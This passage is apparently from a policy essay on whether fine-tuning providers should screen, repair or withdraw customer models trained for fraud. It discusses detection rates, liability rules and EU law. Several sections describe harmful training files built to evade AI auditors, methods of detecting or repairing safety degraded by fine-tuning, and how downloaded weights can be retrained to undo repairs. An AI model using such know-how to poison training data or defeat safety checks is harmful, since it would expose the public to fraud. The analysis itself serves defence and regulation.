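The 56.2 percent detection rate is less precise than it looks. A 1 percent false-alarm rate allows only one false alarm in the 100 audits of honest models, and those audits covered just five models. When the researchers removed only the auditor's ability to run code, detection fell to 4.2 percent at that threshold but hardly changed at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, probably because a few audits gave honest models high scores. Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers can still often evade the auditor, but they used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025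 model, and a stronger auditor might do better now.

The study also didn't test a file like the debt-collection firm's, in which every third transcript shows a fake court official. An AI auditor asked to look for fraud would probably notice those transcripts. The study's harmful files were a harder test because each example in them looked innocent.

Cost is a smaller obstacle now that software can read the files. A basic audit cost Egler and colleagues about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the tuning job. That audit, which read examples and questioned the models, caught only 20.3 percent of the harmful models at the 1 percent threshold, and fuller versions cost more. But even reading an entire file can be cheap. The debt-collection firm's 3,000 transcripts contain about three million tokens. At an illustrative price of 25 cents per million, an AI model could read them all for 75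 cents, compared with $2,000 for an employee's time. Under Hand's formula, a review that was too expensive when a person did it could easily be worth its cost when software does it.

### Results from 2026

A newer approach is to examine a model's internal computations instead of its answers. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, gave the same few prompts to an original model and its tuned version and compared the numbers each computed partway through its network. When 1 percent of the training examples contained harmful medical advice, this comparison separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly. The models' written answers didn't reveal the problem until 7.5 percent of the examples were harmful, even with a technique that exaggerates the effects of tuning.

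That is a good reason not to rely only on questioning the finished model. But the main tests used one very small model (half a billion parameters) and one kind of harmful data. When Parekh tried four models with 5 percent contamination, the method worked less well on one of them. The method also requires access to the model's internal computations, which a hosting provider normally has but an outside inspector may not.

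*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that in three separate runs on 48 clean models, another method wrongly flagged one, two and one of them, or about 2.8 percent of the verdicts. Three of the four false alarms came from the same model, because its tuning had taught it to use the word "record" in nearly every answer. The original model never used it. Customers tune models to change them, so a method that looks for differences will sometimes mislabel intended changes as sabotage.

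### The same data, a different score

Even basic measurements of a tuned model's safety are unstable. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small open-weight models on harmless instruction data. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance events such as the order of the examples. They saved a version of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the data, for a total of 150. They then measured what share of 440 unsafe requests each checkpoint fulfilled.

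In the most extreme case, the same model trained on the same data and settings scored either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed. If the legal limit were 0.78, one customer could pass and another fail with identical files. The direction of the change was more reliable than its size, since tuning on the harmless data made the models substantially worse in every case.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that whether fine-tuning makes a model more or less safe can depend on the model, the task and the method of measurement. They tuned four models on five harmless datasets and asked 1,840 safety questions. Safety generally got worse in the first passes through the data and then improved, and both larger models ended about as safe as they began.

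Some models tuned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard, a widely used automated judge, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A provider that relied on it could therefore block a harmless quiz model.

One customer reports in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a dataset passed OpenAI's tests but later failed them with the same seed and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from recurring, which suggests that the problem was in OpenAI's system, not the customer's data.

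### Most alarms are false

As in the earlier scan example, most alarms will be false because harmful jobs are rare. If one job in 1,000 is harmful, and a check catches 80 percent of harmful jobs but also flags 1 percent of honest ones, 100,000 jobs produce 80 true alarms and 999 false ones. The share of alarms that are right is

80 / (80 + 999) ≈ 7.4 percent.

This result depends heavily on how common harmful jobs are:

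| Share of jobs that are harmful | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

Most alarms would still be false at the measured detection rates. If one job in 1,000 were harmful, about 5 percent of alarms would be right with the 56.2 percent detection rate that Egler and colleagues found. Parekh's method uses a threshold that allows a false-alarm rate of up to 2.5 percent. At 2.5 percent, even if the method caught all 100 harmful jobs in 100,000, it would also raise about 2,500 false alarms, and about 4 percent of its alarms would be right.

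So a duty to act on every alarm is reasonable only if the provider can meet it by reviewing the flagged file. If the provider had to refuse every flagged job, it would turn away about 12 honest customers for each harmful one. Reading 30 transcripts from each of the 1,079 flagged files, at $20 a file, would cost about $21,600. That is little compared with the $32 million that 80 frauds of $400,000 each would take, even if the samples exposed only some of them.

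Adding a different second check makes the alarms much more reliable. If it also catches 80 percent of harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's, 64 true alarms and about ten false ones remain. About 86 percent of alarms are then right, although the provider misses 36 harmful jobs instead of 20. Running the same check again might help much less because it could repeat its mistakes. In *Localize-and-Detect*, the honest model with the word "record" failed all three runs, but a person who knew its purpose could have cleared it in a minute.

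Combining several audits may also help. Egler and colleagues passed the results of ten audits to an eleventh, which could include further investigation before a verdict. With only the basic tools, this raised detection from 5.6 to 49.4 percent, with no false alarms on the five harmless models tested. Five models are too few to show that the method would stay that accurate across thousands of customers, but the result supports review in stages.

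### Secrets, personal data and small providers

Customers have good reasons to object to monitoring. A training file may contain details of a company's unreleased products or a bank's customer records. The people in those records never agreed to let a provider's employees read about them.

Automated checks address part of this objection. Microsoft runs its evaluations in a separate workspace for each customer and doesn't store the training data for these evaluations. Its human reviewers can see only messages that its system has flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern, and for models deployed in Europe, those reviewers work in Europe. Scanning every file automatically and having people review a few is much less intrusive than letting staff browse the files.

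Under zero data retention, OpenAI promises approved customers that it won't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. OpenAI says fine-tuning jobs and uploaded files aren't eligible and stay on its system until someone deletes them. A duty to check training files therefore wouldn't break OpenAI's current promise.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a compromise for monitoring live use, called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across many interactions, while the text stays on the customer's own computers or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem, not what anyone wrote. Customers can choose to share the text if they want to appeal.

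This works well for a hospital that wants to clear its name but badly for the debt-collection victims, because the firm that defrauded them would hold the only readable copy of the messages. Providers should therefore screen customers before offering such privacy, as OpenAI does by requiring its approval. Excluding firms with no track record would leave honest ones with less privacy, but it would keep evidence available for the accounts the provider knows least about.

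A small provider may be able to afford scanning software but not a review team. Risk tiers could reduce the burden by requiring an automated scan of every job and closer review only for new customers, tools that contact the public, and models the customer can download. Microsoft already limits GPT-5 reinforcement fine-tuning to approved customers. Exempting small providers altogether would be a mistake, because fraudulent customers would soon learn which companies didn't check.

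### Does the EU's ban on general monitoring apply?

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars authorities from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. Authorities can still issue orders about specific material. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), the EU's highest court let national courts order Facebook to remove posts identical or equivalent to one they had found illegal, as long as Facebook didn't have to assess each post independently.

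In *Scarlet Extended v. SABAM* (2011), the same court explained the reasons for an earlier version of the ban. A Belgian copyright society wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, permanently and at the provider's expense. The court refused because it thought the system would be complicated and costly, would intrude on customers' privacy, and might block lawful material that the software couldn't distinguish from unlawful copies.

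Article 8 may not cover much of what a fine-tuning provider does. It protects intermediaries when they transmit or store other people's information, which includes storing the customer's file but arguably not training a new model on it. The EU could also create an exception in a later law, but only within limits, because the court based its *Scarlet* ruling partly on fundamental rights that ordinary legislation can't override.

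The reasons for the ban don't all apply equally to training files. Cost matters less when a basic audit is a small fraction of the price of the fine-tuning job. Free expression is also less of a concern than on a social network, because rejecting a file doesn't remove anything from public debate. The worry about accuracy applies fully, as the 999 false alarms show.

Privacy is a harder question. A provider can reasonably check what it is teaching a model to do because it is making something out of the customer's data, just as a locksmith who cuts a key can reasonably ask which door it opens. The fact that the provider already processes every training example is a weaker justification, since a postal sorting machine also processes every letter and that does not entitle the post office to read the mail.

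Live monitoring comes closer to what the court rejected in *Scarlet*, because it is continuous and covers conversations with people who may not know that the provider exists. Legislators could respect the reasons for the ban by requiring one automated check of every training file, and closer monitoring of live use only after an alarm or a credible complaint.

The United States has no equally broad ban, but a monitoring law could complicate criminal cases there. Federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they discover, but not to search for it. If Congress ordered providers to search every training file for evidence of crimes, defendants could argue that the provider acted as a government agent and needed a warrant. A rule that served only to compensate victims would carry less of that risk.

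### Checks, results or records

A monitoring law could require providers to run specific checks, achieve a specific result, or keep records that link a harmful message to the model that generated it. The evidence supports some of these duties much more strongly than others.

The evidence doesn't yet support a duty to achieve particular results, such as keeping tuned models below a maximum harmfulness score. Changing only the random seed can shift the score by nine points out of 100, and an automated judge may count nonsense as harm. Providers could also choose the benchmark on which their models look best. A seemingly more modest rule would require that a tuned model not be much less safe than the original, but the studies by Fraser and colleagues and by Vishnubhotla and colleagues differ on how often harmless tuning would violate it.

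The evidence supports requiring providers to run specified checks, as long as nobody treats passing them as proof of safety. The provider would scan each training file for listed harms, including fraud, compare the tuned model with the original, and have a person promptly review serious alarms. It should also regularly test these checks on files known to be harmful or harmless and record the error rates. A regulator would have to keep the list of harms up to date.

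The case for keeping records is even stronger, because it doesn't depend on recognizing harm in advance. Current practice leaves large gaps. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but may keep them longer to protect others from harm. Customers can delete their training files at either company, so a fraudulent firm can destroy the evidence.

A provider could close much of this gap without keeping every conversation. For each message, it could store the date, the tuned model's identity and hashes, which are short codes computed from the sentences. Given a victim's message, the provider could then compute its hashes and search for them in the records. At 200 bytes per message, the 20 million messages a month that Indeed sent would need only four gigabytes of storage. The provider would also keep the customer's identity, the training file and the results of its checks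 for a fixed period. The EU's AI Act sets a precedent by requiring providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

Tracing has limits too. A customer that rewrites messages before sending them may prevent a match, and someone could recover short or predictable sentences from their hashes by guessing. If the customer downloads the model, the provider can record who took it but not what it later wrote. European courts may also object to blanket retention. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's highest court struck down a law that made phone and internet companies keep records of nearly everyone's communications. A tracing law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it covered only tuned models that write to the public, set a short retention period, and allowed searches only for a specific message.

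### The debt-collection case with monitoring

Suppose the law requires providers to run a fraud scan and keep tracing records, and lets victims sue a provider that neglects either duty. If 1,000 of the 3,000 transcripts show a fake court official, a provider that skipped the scan would owe the $400,000, because the scan would probably have flagged them.

If only ten transcripts show the fraud, the provider might run every required check properly and still miss it. It would owe nothing for training the model, but the records could still reduce the loss. In the earlier example, a complaint on day 15 could have stopped the losses at $170,000. If an earlier victim can use the records to identify the provider by day five, and the provider again acts within two days, the loss is $70,000.

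## When should a provider have to refuse, alter or withdraw a customer's model?

An alarm or a complaint helps victims only if the provider acts on it. The provider can reject the customer or the file before training, change what the model learns during training or just after it, or switch the model off once it is running. Each step can hurt an honest customer, so a rule has to specify what evidence justifies the step, how quickly the provider must take it and who pays for mistakes.

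### Turning away a customer or a file

A provider can refuse a customer before seeing any training data. OpenAI may ask for proof of identity before giving access to certain products or models, according to its *API Organization Verification*. A business gives its registered name and address, often a tax or registration number, and information about its activities or how it plans to use OpenAI's products. An individual shows a government ID, sometimes with a selfie, and can verify only one account or organization.

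These checks wouldn't reveal that the debt-collection firm was dishonest, because a new firm with genuine papers would pass. They would help more after the fraud, when victims need to know who ran the firm. People who commit fraud through a company are generally liable for it themselves, so victims can still sue them after the firm dissolves. The ID may belong to a stand-in with no money, but a stand-in can at least tell investigators who arranged it.

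With access tiers, providers require more proof from customers where the danger is greater. OpenAI has a special program for life-science customers who need a less restricted service, and Microsoft lets only approved customers use reinforcement fine-tuning on GPT-5. A tier aimed at fraud would cover models that contact the public about money. Many American states license debt collectors, so a provider could ask for a license number and look it up in minutes. The debt-collection firm would then have to forge a license or claim to be in another business, and a training file full of payment plans would make that claim hard to believe.

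Verification also burdens honest customers. OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries on its list, gives no further details about individual decisions and won't override a result manually. A customer can appeal only if its notice offers an appeal. But a rejected customer keeps the access it already had.

Customers have also complained about wrongly rejected files. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, the customer had run the whole dataset through OpenAI's moderation tool at a very sensitive setting, which flagged nothing. Another customer objected to investing time and money in a dataset only to have OpenAI block it a month later. The data in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* taught a model to plan data analyses, a harmless task. The reply there told customers to wait a day or two before resubmitting rejected jobs.

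Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a Microsoft customer whose training job failed a scan for violent content. The customer was training a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, and couldn't remove the violent examples because the classifier needed them. Microsoft had already approved the customer to change the content filters on its finished models, but the scan of the training data still blocked the job. A scan that checks the words in a file but not the purpose of the model will keep wrongly blocking jobs like this one.

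A refusal shouldn't be automatic, because it could cost honest customers far more than a review would cost. As a rough calculation, if each of the 999 honest customers flagged in the earlier example lost $5,000 while it rewrote its data or moved to a competitor, refusing every flagged job would cost them about $5 million. Having someone read samples of the flagged files would cost $21,600. How often providers refuse honest customers can't be determined from a few complaints.

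### Reasons and appeals

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to explain content moderation decisions to affected users, according to the guide *All DSA Articles*. Article 20 lets users contest such decisions, including service suspensions and account closures, through the company's internal complaint system. Users have at least six months to complain, and the company can't rely on software alone to decide complaints.

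Article 20 applies only to online platforms, which spread users' material to the public, and it exempts most small ones. A fine-tuning service that stores a private file is probably a host but not a platform. If so, it would have to give customers reasons for its decisions but would not have to offer an appeal.

Honest customers need both a reason for the provider's decision and a person who can review it. Without a reason, the customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* couldn't tell whether to fix the data or wait for OpenAI to fix its filter. Ayala's organization knew the reason but needed a person who could consider what the classifier was for.

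The main argument against giving reasons is that dishonest customers would learn what to hide. Microsoft's message to Ayala named the type of harm and had a space for the line numbers of sample passages. A fraudulent firm could delete those lines and try again. The provider can limit this by comparing each new upload with the rejected one. If a reviewer suspects fraud, the provider could also name the category without identifying the lines. Similarly, Article 17 doesn't require hosts to give reasons for removing deceptive high-volume commercial content.

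A provider should have to refuse a fine-tuning job once a person has read the flagged examples and found that they teach the model to do something unlawful, or when a customer in a riskier tier can't prove its identity. A software alarm should only pause the job. The model can't harm anyone before it is trained, so the deadline at this stage mainly protects the customer. Three working days to review an alarm, and five more for a different employee to decide an appeal, would be reasonable.

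A provider that refuses in good faith after a proper review should return any fee and owe nothing else, even if it was wrong, because the customer can usually go elsewhere. If it ignored the customer's appeal or never reviewed the alarm, it should also pay for the customer's wasted work. If it accepts a file that a careful reviewer would have refused, it should compensate the victims.

### Changing what the model learns

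If a business's harmless data would weaken a model's safety training, the provider should try to teach the model the business's task while preserving its refusals of harmful requests. Refusing to fine-tune the model is a poor answer, because the business did nothing wrong and still needs the model.

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. In the first, before any customer fine-tunes the model, the researchers train it to refuse harmful requests and to have a nearly flat loss (the measure of improbability that training reduces) around harmful examples. Where the loss is flat, small changes to the parameters barely affect it, so a harmful example gives later training little indication of how to change them.

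The second stage takes place during the customer's job. For each example, the software compares how probable the model finds the customer's answer *y* with how probable it finds a stock refusal *y*ᵣ, given the prompt *x*:

r = log [ p(y | x) / p(yᵣ | x) ].

It then turns the scores in each small batch of examples into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / τ).

The setting τ controls how much more weight high-scoring examples get. If τ is 1 and a batch contains two examples with scores of 2 and −2, the first gets about 98 percent of the weight and the second about 2 percent. The model therefore learns very little from an answer that it has a strong tendency to refuse to give.

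Harmful examples could still gradually weaken the refusals that the weights depend on. To guard against this, Nguyen and colleagues simulate a push toward harmful answers during the first stage and train the model to keep refusing after it. In a test on math problems where a fifth of the training examples were harmful, the flat loss alone cut harmful answers from 23.9 to 13.0 percent. Adding the weights lowered the rate to 4.4 percent, and adding the simulated push as well lowered it to 1.2 percent.

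*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also intervenes during training. Attention is the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, and the method penalizes attention patterns that are stronger for harmful answers than for refusals. This added about three minutes to an 11-minute job.

A provider can instead wait until the customer's job is finished and then repair the model. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, found that a single example can be enough:

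1. They collect 256 harmful requests and pair each with a refusal.
2. An algorithm looks for the pair that best restores the original model's answers to harmful requests without changing the tuned model's answers on the customer's task. It chose a question about how to bypass security checks, with a polite refusal.
3. The tuned model trains on that pair for ten passes, which takes a minute or two.

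They explain that training on refusals of very different requests shifts the model's parameters in almost the same few directions, roughly opposite to the shift from harmful examples. One refusal can therefore have much the same effect as many. For GPT-4.1 they used ten examples because OpenAI's service requires at least that many.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) retested this repair in *SLDR* against their own method, which trains a small add-on and switches it on only when a request looks harmful. The task scores below are out of 100.

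| Method and test | Harmful answers without it | With it | Task score without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Antibody*, average of four tasks | 33.6% | 7.0% | 62.6 | 63.5 |
| *Antibody*, general instructions only | 39.5% | 24.2% | 61.4 | 58.1 |
| *Surgery*, math problems | 23.1% | 8.4% | 65.6 | 68.7 |
| *Safety at One Shot*, GPT-4.1 writing database queries | 12.4% | 0% | 100 | 99.8 |
| The same repair in the *SLDR* retest, Llama 3.1 | 11.5% | 4.1% | 92.4 | 90.6 |
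| *SLDR*, Llama 3.1 | 11.5% | 0.1% | 92.4 | 92.3 |

Only the last two rows are directly comparable, because the papers used different models, data and judges. But these defenses tend to do better in their inventors' tests than in other people's. The one-example repair left some harmful answers in the retest, and it cut accuracy on a news-sorting task from 83 to 76 percent. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) gave many defenses the same tests and found that several, including *Surgery*, barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning. They used harmless training data and ran each test once, so their result doesn't refute Liu and colleagues, who mixed in harmful examples. Still, the result suggests that a law shouldn't prescribe a particular method.

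A repair can also restore a model's general refusals without fully undoing the harm from fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 percent. But when they tried to provoke unfair lending decisions, the share of its answers citing traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7 to 95.8 percent. After a repair and a further adjustment while the model was running, it refused 97.5 percent of general harmful requests, more than the original model, but still cited those traits in 83.3 percent of its answers about lending.

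The same thing would probably happen with the debt-collection model. A repaired version might refuse to explain how to build a bomb but still pose as a court official. *Antibody* might not stop the training either, because its weights depend on the model's tendency to refuse. In the firm's transcripts, the other person asks what they owe, and nothing in that question would prompt a model to refuse. Conversely, the method might give too little weight to the violent examples that Ayala's classifier needed. Nguyen and colleagues tested neither kind of data.

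### Repairs that the customer didn't ask for

The customer paid for a model that behaves like the examples it supplied, so a provider that changes that behavior without telling the customer may break the contract. The change may also hurt someone. If a repair taught Ayala's classifier to refuse violent text instead of labeling it, people relying on the labels could miss threats. In the *SLDR* retest, the one-example repair even made a model slightly less safe when the customer's data had been clean. The repair raised the model's harmful answers from 1.6 to 3.4 percent and lowered its task accuracy by 1.6 points.

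The provider should therefore tell the customer about a repair, share the test results from before and after, and let the customer try the repaired model before it goes live. If the customer doesn't want the repair, the provider can cancel the job and refund the fee, since it shouldn't have to host a model it considers unsafe.

Some repairs are easier to explain because they leave the customer's model unchanged. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a small separate network that reads each prompt and triggers a refusal if it is harmful, while the tuned model answers the rest. This cut the rate of harmful responses from 19–31 percent to below 1 percent and kept average task accuracy within 1 percent of the tuned model's. The provider can also switch off such a filter if it blocks the wrong requests.

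Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a hosted model would remain within the provider's control even if the provider left it alone. According to IBF Solutions, a product-safety consultancy, a manufacturer still in control can't blame a later defect on events after the sale if necessary updates were missing. A European provider may worry that repairing a model makes it more responsible for that model, but ignoring a weakness it has found is the greater risk.

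A provider that hosts a customer's model shares responsibility for its safety with the customer, which chooses the data and the purpose and may know about dangers in its own business that the provider can't see. Liu and colleagues go too far when they write that hosting places "complete responsibility" for safety on the provider.

A provider should have to alter a customer's model when repeated tests show that it complies with many more harmful requests than the original did and nothing in the file suggests bad intent. The tests need repeating because chance alone can move the scores by several points. The provider should repair the model before it goes live. If the provider discovers the weakness later, it should add a filter within days and offer a permanent repair once the customer has tested one.

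The provider should pay for the repair, which takes minutes of computing, and for any losses from a repair it did not disclose. A customer that knew about the repair and skipped its own tests should bear its own business losses.

### Switching off a running model

Withdrawal can mean suspending a model, deleting it or barring the customer. Suspension should come first because it stops the messages at once and the provider can reverse it. Deleting a model that is already suspended gives no one any more protection, and it destroys evidence.

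Providers already withdraw hosted models for business reasons, so they can also switch off a single fraudulent one. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and sometimes only two weeks for previews, with shorter notice if safety or compliance requires it. OpenAI set October 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for customers' tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

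OpenAI usually allows seven days between a warning and a cutoff, which would be too long in a case of fraud. At $10,000 a day, the debt-collection firm could take another $70,000 in that time.

OpenAI can also block individual end users if the customer labels each one with a code. That makes sense when one user of an honest company's chatbot asks for help with a weapon. In the debt-collection case, however, the end users are the victims. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock a code, so anyone it blocks by mistake has no real appeal.

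A provider should have to suspend a model once it has credible evidence that the particular model is harming people, such as screenshots that match the provider's records. The two-day deadline from the notice rule would suit this duty too. If someone's life may be in danger, the provider should suspend the model immediately and check the evidence afterward. The customer should be able to respond within a few days, before the provider permanently closes the customer's account.

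Mistakenly suspending Indeed's model for two days would hold up roughly 1.3 million messages to job seekers. For a large, established customer, the provider could begin by blocking only the kind of message in the complaint. If it suspends a model in good faith but is wrong, it should refund the hosting fees for that period, and anyone who knowingly made a false complaint should pay for the customer's other losses. If the provider misses its deadline, it should pay for victims' losses after that date.

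### Keeping the evidence and keeping the customer out

When a provider suspends a model, it should also stop the customer from deleting anything, and keep the tuned model, the training file, the customer's instructions and any messages it still has. American federal courts can penalize a company that lets electronic evidence disappear once it should expect a lawsuit, but a provider may not expect one from strangers who don't yet know its name, so a specific rule would be clearer. Three years would be a sensible minimum for keeping the files, to match the deadline for suing under the Product Liability Directive. The files may contain honest people's account details, so the provider should seal them and open them only for investigators or a court.

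Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosts to tell the authorities when they suspect serious crimes that threaten life or safety. Most fraud falls outside that duty. A rule for fine-tuning could extend the duty to serious fraud, since the police, unlike a provider, can freeze a bank account.

Barring the firm doesn't help if its owners come back under another name. OpenAI's limit of one verification per person makes this harder, but the owners can recruit someone else to open the account. They may be less willing to write 3,000 new transcripts, so the provider could compare each new training file with those of customers it has barred. This would catch anyone who reused most of an old file.

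Providers could also share a list of barred customers, so that those customers couldn't move to another provider. But one provider's mistake would then shut an honest business out of the whole market. Providers should tell customers why they are on the list and let them contest their listing, and old entries should expire.

### Once the customer has the weights

None of this stops a customer from using a model they have already downloaded, and Tinker lets its customers download theirs. A website that shares models may remove a public copy, but a fraudulent firm has no reason to publish one.

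The repairs also don't reliably last once the customer downloads the model. The customer can leave out a filter that runs beside the model, such as the one in *HyperSafe*, or retrain the model to undo repairs to its weights. Repairing a model before download protects honest customers from accidents but does little to stop dishonest ones.

The download is the provider's last chance to prevent harm, so the provider should complete every check before releasing the weights. It should verify the customer, have someone resolve any alarm, test the model and keep a copy. It might also require new customers to run their models on its computers for 30 days before downloading them. In the debt-collection case, the day-15 complaint would have arrived during that period. The delay would mainly stop firms in a hurry, because a patient firm could behave well for a month and then download its model.

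These rules would probably still prevent some misuse, although providers could object that skilled customers can avoid them by downloading an open-weight model and training it at home. Many companies pay for hosted fine-tuning because they lack the computers or the engineers, and some fraudsters presumably lack them too. The ability to train at home is a better argument against making providers pay for everything a downloaded model ever does. Services would probably respond to that liability by ending downloads, and honest customers could no longer move their models to another host.

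A provider that released a model carefully should therefore not be liable for what the customer later does with it. If the provider released the model despite a serious alarm it had not resolved, it should be liable for the whole loss, because it gave up its only means of limiting the harm.

### The debt-collection case under the three duties

If 1,000 of the 3,000 transcripts show a fake court official, the provider should refuse the job. If it trains the model anyway, it owes the victims $400,000. Repairing the model would be no defense, because general repairs don't target the firm's script and the provider should never have trained on those transcripts.

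If only ten transcripts show the fraud and they trigger no alert, the provider has no duty to refuse the file. Tests of the model's general refusals might also reveal nothing to fix. The outcome then depends on what the provider does after the complaint on day 15, and on whether the firm already has the weights.

| With ten fraudulent transcripts | Victims lose | Provider owes |
|---|---|---|
| The provider suspends the model within two days | $170,000 | Nothing |
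| It warns the firm and waits seven days | $220,000 | $50,000 |
| The firm had already downloaded the model after proper checks | $400,000 | Nothing |
| The firm had already downloaded it despite an unresolved serious alarm | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The last row assumes the scan raised an alarm. If the provider owes nothing, the victims can still sue the people who ran the firm, provided someone checked those people's identities.

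## How does each rule change what providers spend on defenses?

A provider pays for scans, reviewers and repairs itself, but most of the benefit goes to strangers. Its spending therefore depends on how much of the strangers' losses the law makes it pay. An invented example shows how much each rule changes that spending.

Suppose a provider runs 100,000 fine-tuning jobs a year, and 100 of them produce models that each cost victims $200,000. Basic screening costs $1 million a year, stops half of the harmful jobs and wrongly blocks 100 honest ones. Strong screening costs $4 million, stops 80 percent of the harmful jobs and wrongly blocks 500 honest ones. Each wrong block costs the provider $400 in lost profit and the customer $1,600.

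| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | No screening | Basic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' losses | 20.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Screening | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Wrong blocks, cost to the provider | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Wrong blocks, cost to customers | 0 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Total | 20.0 | 11.2 | 9.0 |

Strong screening has the lowest total cost. It prevents $6 million more in losses than basic screening and costs $3.8 million more, including the cost of mistaken blocks. But the provider bears only some of these costs, and which ones it bears depends on the law.

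### What the provider chooses

| What the provider pays, in millions of dollars | No screening | Basic | Strong | Its cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | 0 | 1.04 | 4.2 | None |
| Liability for known harm, if not looking means not knowing | 0 | At least 1.04 | At least 4.2 | None |
| Negligence, with strong screening as the standard | 20.0 | 11.04 | 4.2 | Strong |
| Strict liability for all losses | 20.0 | 11.04 | 8.2 | Strong |
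| Strict liability for a 20 percent share | 4.0 | 3.04 | 5.0 | Basic |

Under immunity, whatever a provider spends on screening reduces its profit by the same amount. Knowledge-based liability has the same effect if a provider can avoid knowing about misuse by not screening for it.

That rule does give the provider a reason to answer complaints. In the debt-collection case, $230,000 of the $400,000 was lost after the two days allowed for acting on the complaint. If all 100 harmful jobs followed that pattern, prompt suspensions would cut yearly losses from $20 million to $8.5 million without any screening. If only a quarter of the jobs led to a traceable complaint, losses would still be about $17.1 million.

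Negligence works well here because the provider can avoid all liability by doing what the court expects. A court using the Hand formula would expect strong screening, since it costs $3.8 million more than basic screening and prevents $6 million in losses. Basic screening would cost the provider $11.04 million if it had to pay for all 50 remaining frauds, or $7.04 million if it had to pay only for the 30 that strong screening would have stopped. Both are more than the $4.2 million cost of strong screening.

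Under strict liability, the provider also pays damages for the 20 harmful jobs that get past strong screening. It still chooses strong screening because it would owe more in damages under the alternatives.

Making the provider pay only a share of the losses weakens its incentive to screen. Moving from basic to strong screening costs $3.16 million more and prevents $6 million in losses, but a provider with a 20 percent share saves only $1.2 million. Under strict liability, strong screening saves the provider money only if its share is at least about 53 percent. Below about 10.4 percent, its cheapest option is not to screen at all. A provider that courts always found 10 percent responsible, as in one version of the debt-collection case, would save $40,000 a year by dropping the basic scan.

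### Careful providers can still do too much business

Negligence and full strict liability lead to the same screening in this example but different prices. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains the difference with taxis. Under negligence, a careful taxi company doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so its fares don't include their cost. As a result, fares are too low, people take too many rides, and too many pedestrians get hurt. Under strict liability, the fares include the cost of those accidents. The argument assumes a competitive market, courts that judge care correctly, and lawsuits that cost nothing.

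In the fine-tuning example, strong screening costs the provider $42 a job under negligence and $82 under strict liability. The $40 difference is the harm done by the remaining 20 models, spread over all the jobs. Under negligence the price doesn't include that $40, so some customers will order a job that is worth less to them than its full cost.

The difference is much larger if each harmful job costs victims $2 million instead of $200,000. Strong screening leaves $40 million in losses, and strict liability costs the provider $44.2 million a year. At $400 a job, its margin before these costs is about $40 million, so it must raise its prices by at least $42 a job or leave the market. Under negligence, it would still pay only $4.2 million and keep most of its profit, while victims would lose $40 million.

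A provider's exit is not always a failure of the rule, because a service that can't cover the harm it causes, even at a higher price, may not be worth having. But if a typical honest job is worth $1,600 more to the customer than its price, customers gain about $160 million a year, far more than the $45 million total cost of screening, wrong blocks and the remaining fraud. That service should survive, and most customers would pay the extra $42.

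### Customers who can't pay

A judgment-proof customer, who can't pay the full damages a court might award, has little to fear from a lawsuit. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that such injurers take too many risks and too little care, and have less reason to buy insurance.

If someone with $30,000 bought full coverage against a liability of $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Likewise, if the honest business with the unread call-center logs has $100,000 and could cause $400,000 in harm, 75% of its premium would protect other people, so it may reasonably decide not to buy insurance.

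One remedy is to require anyone engaging in the activity to first have a minimum amount of assets or liability insurance. Shavell (2005) analyzes both requirements, which improve incentives and make victims more likely to be compensated. A provider could write similar requirements into its contracts, but insurance wouldn't cover a customer's deliberate fraud, and a large deposit would keep out many honest start-ups.

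The other remedy is to make the provider liable. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that serves safe and harmful firms but can't tell them apart without an audit. The platform sets a price and decides how much to spend on auditing. In the version closest to fine-tuning, the people who get hurt never agreed to deal with the harmful firms. If those firms can pay in full for the harm they cause, making the platform liable adds nothing. If they can't, liability gives the platform a reason to raise its price or audit more.

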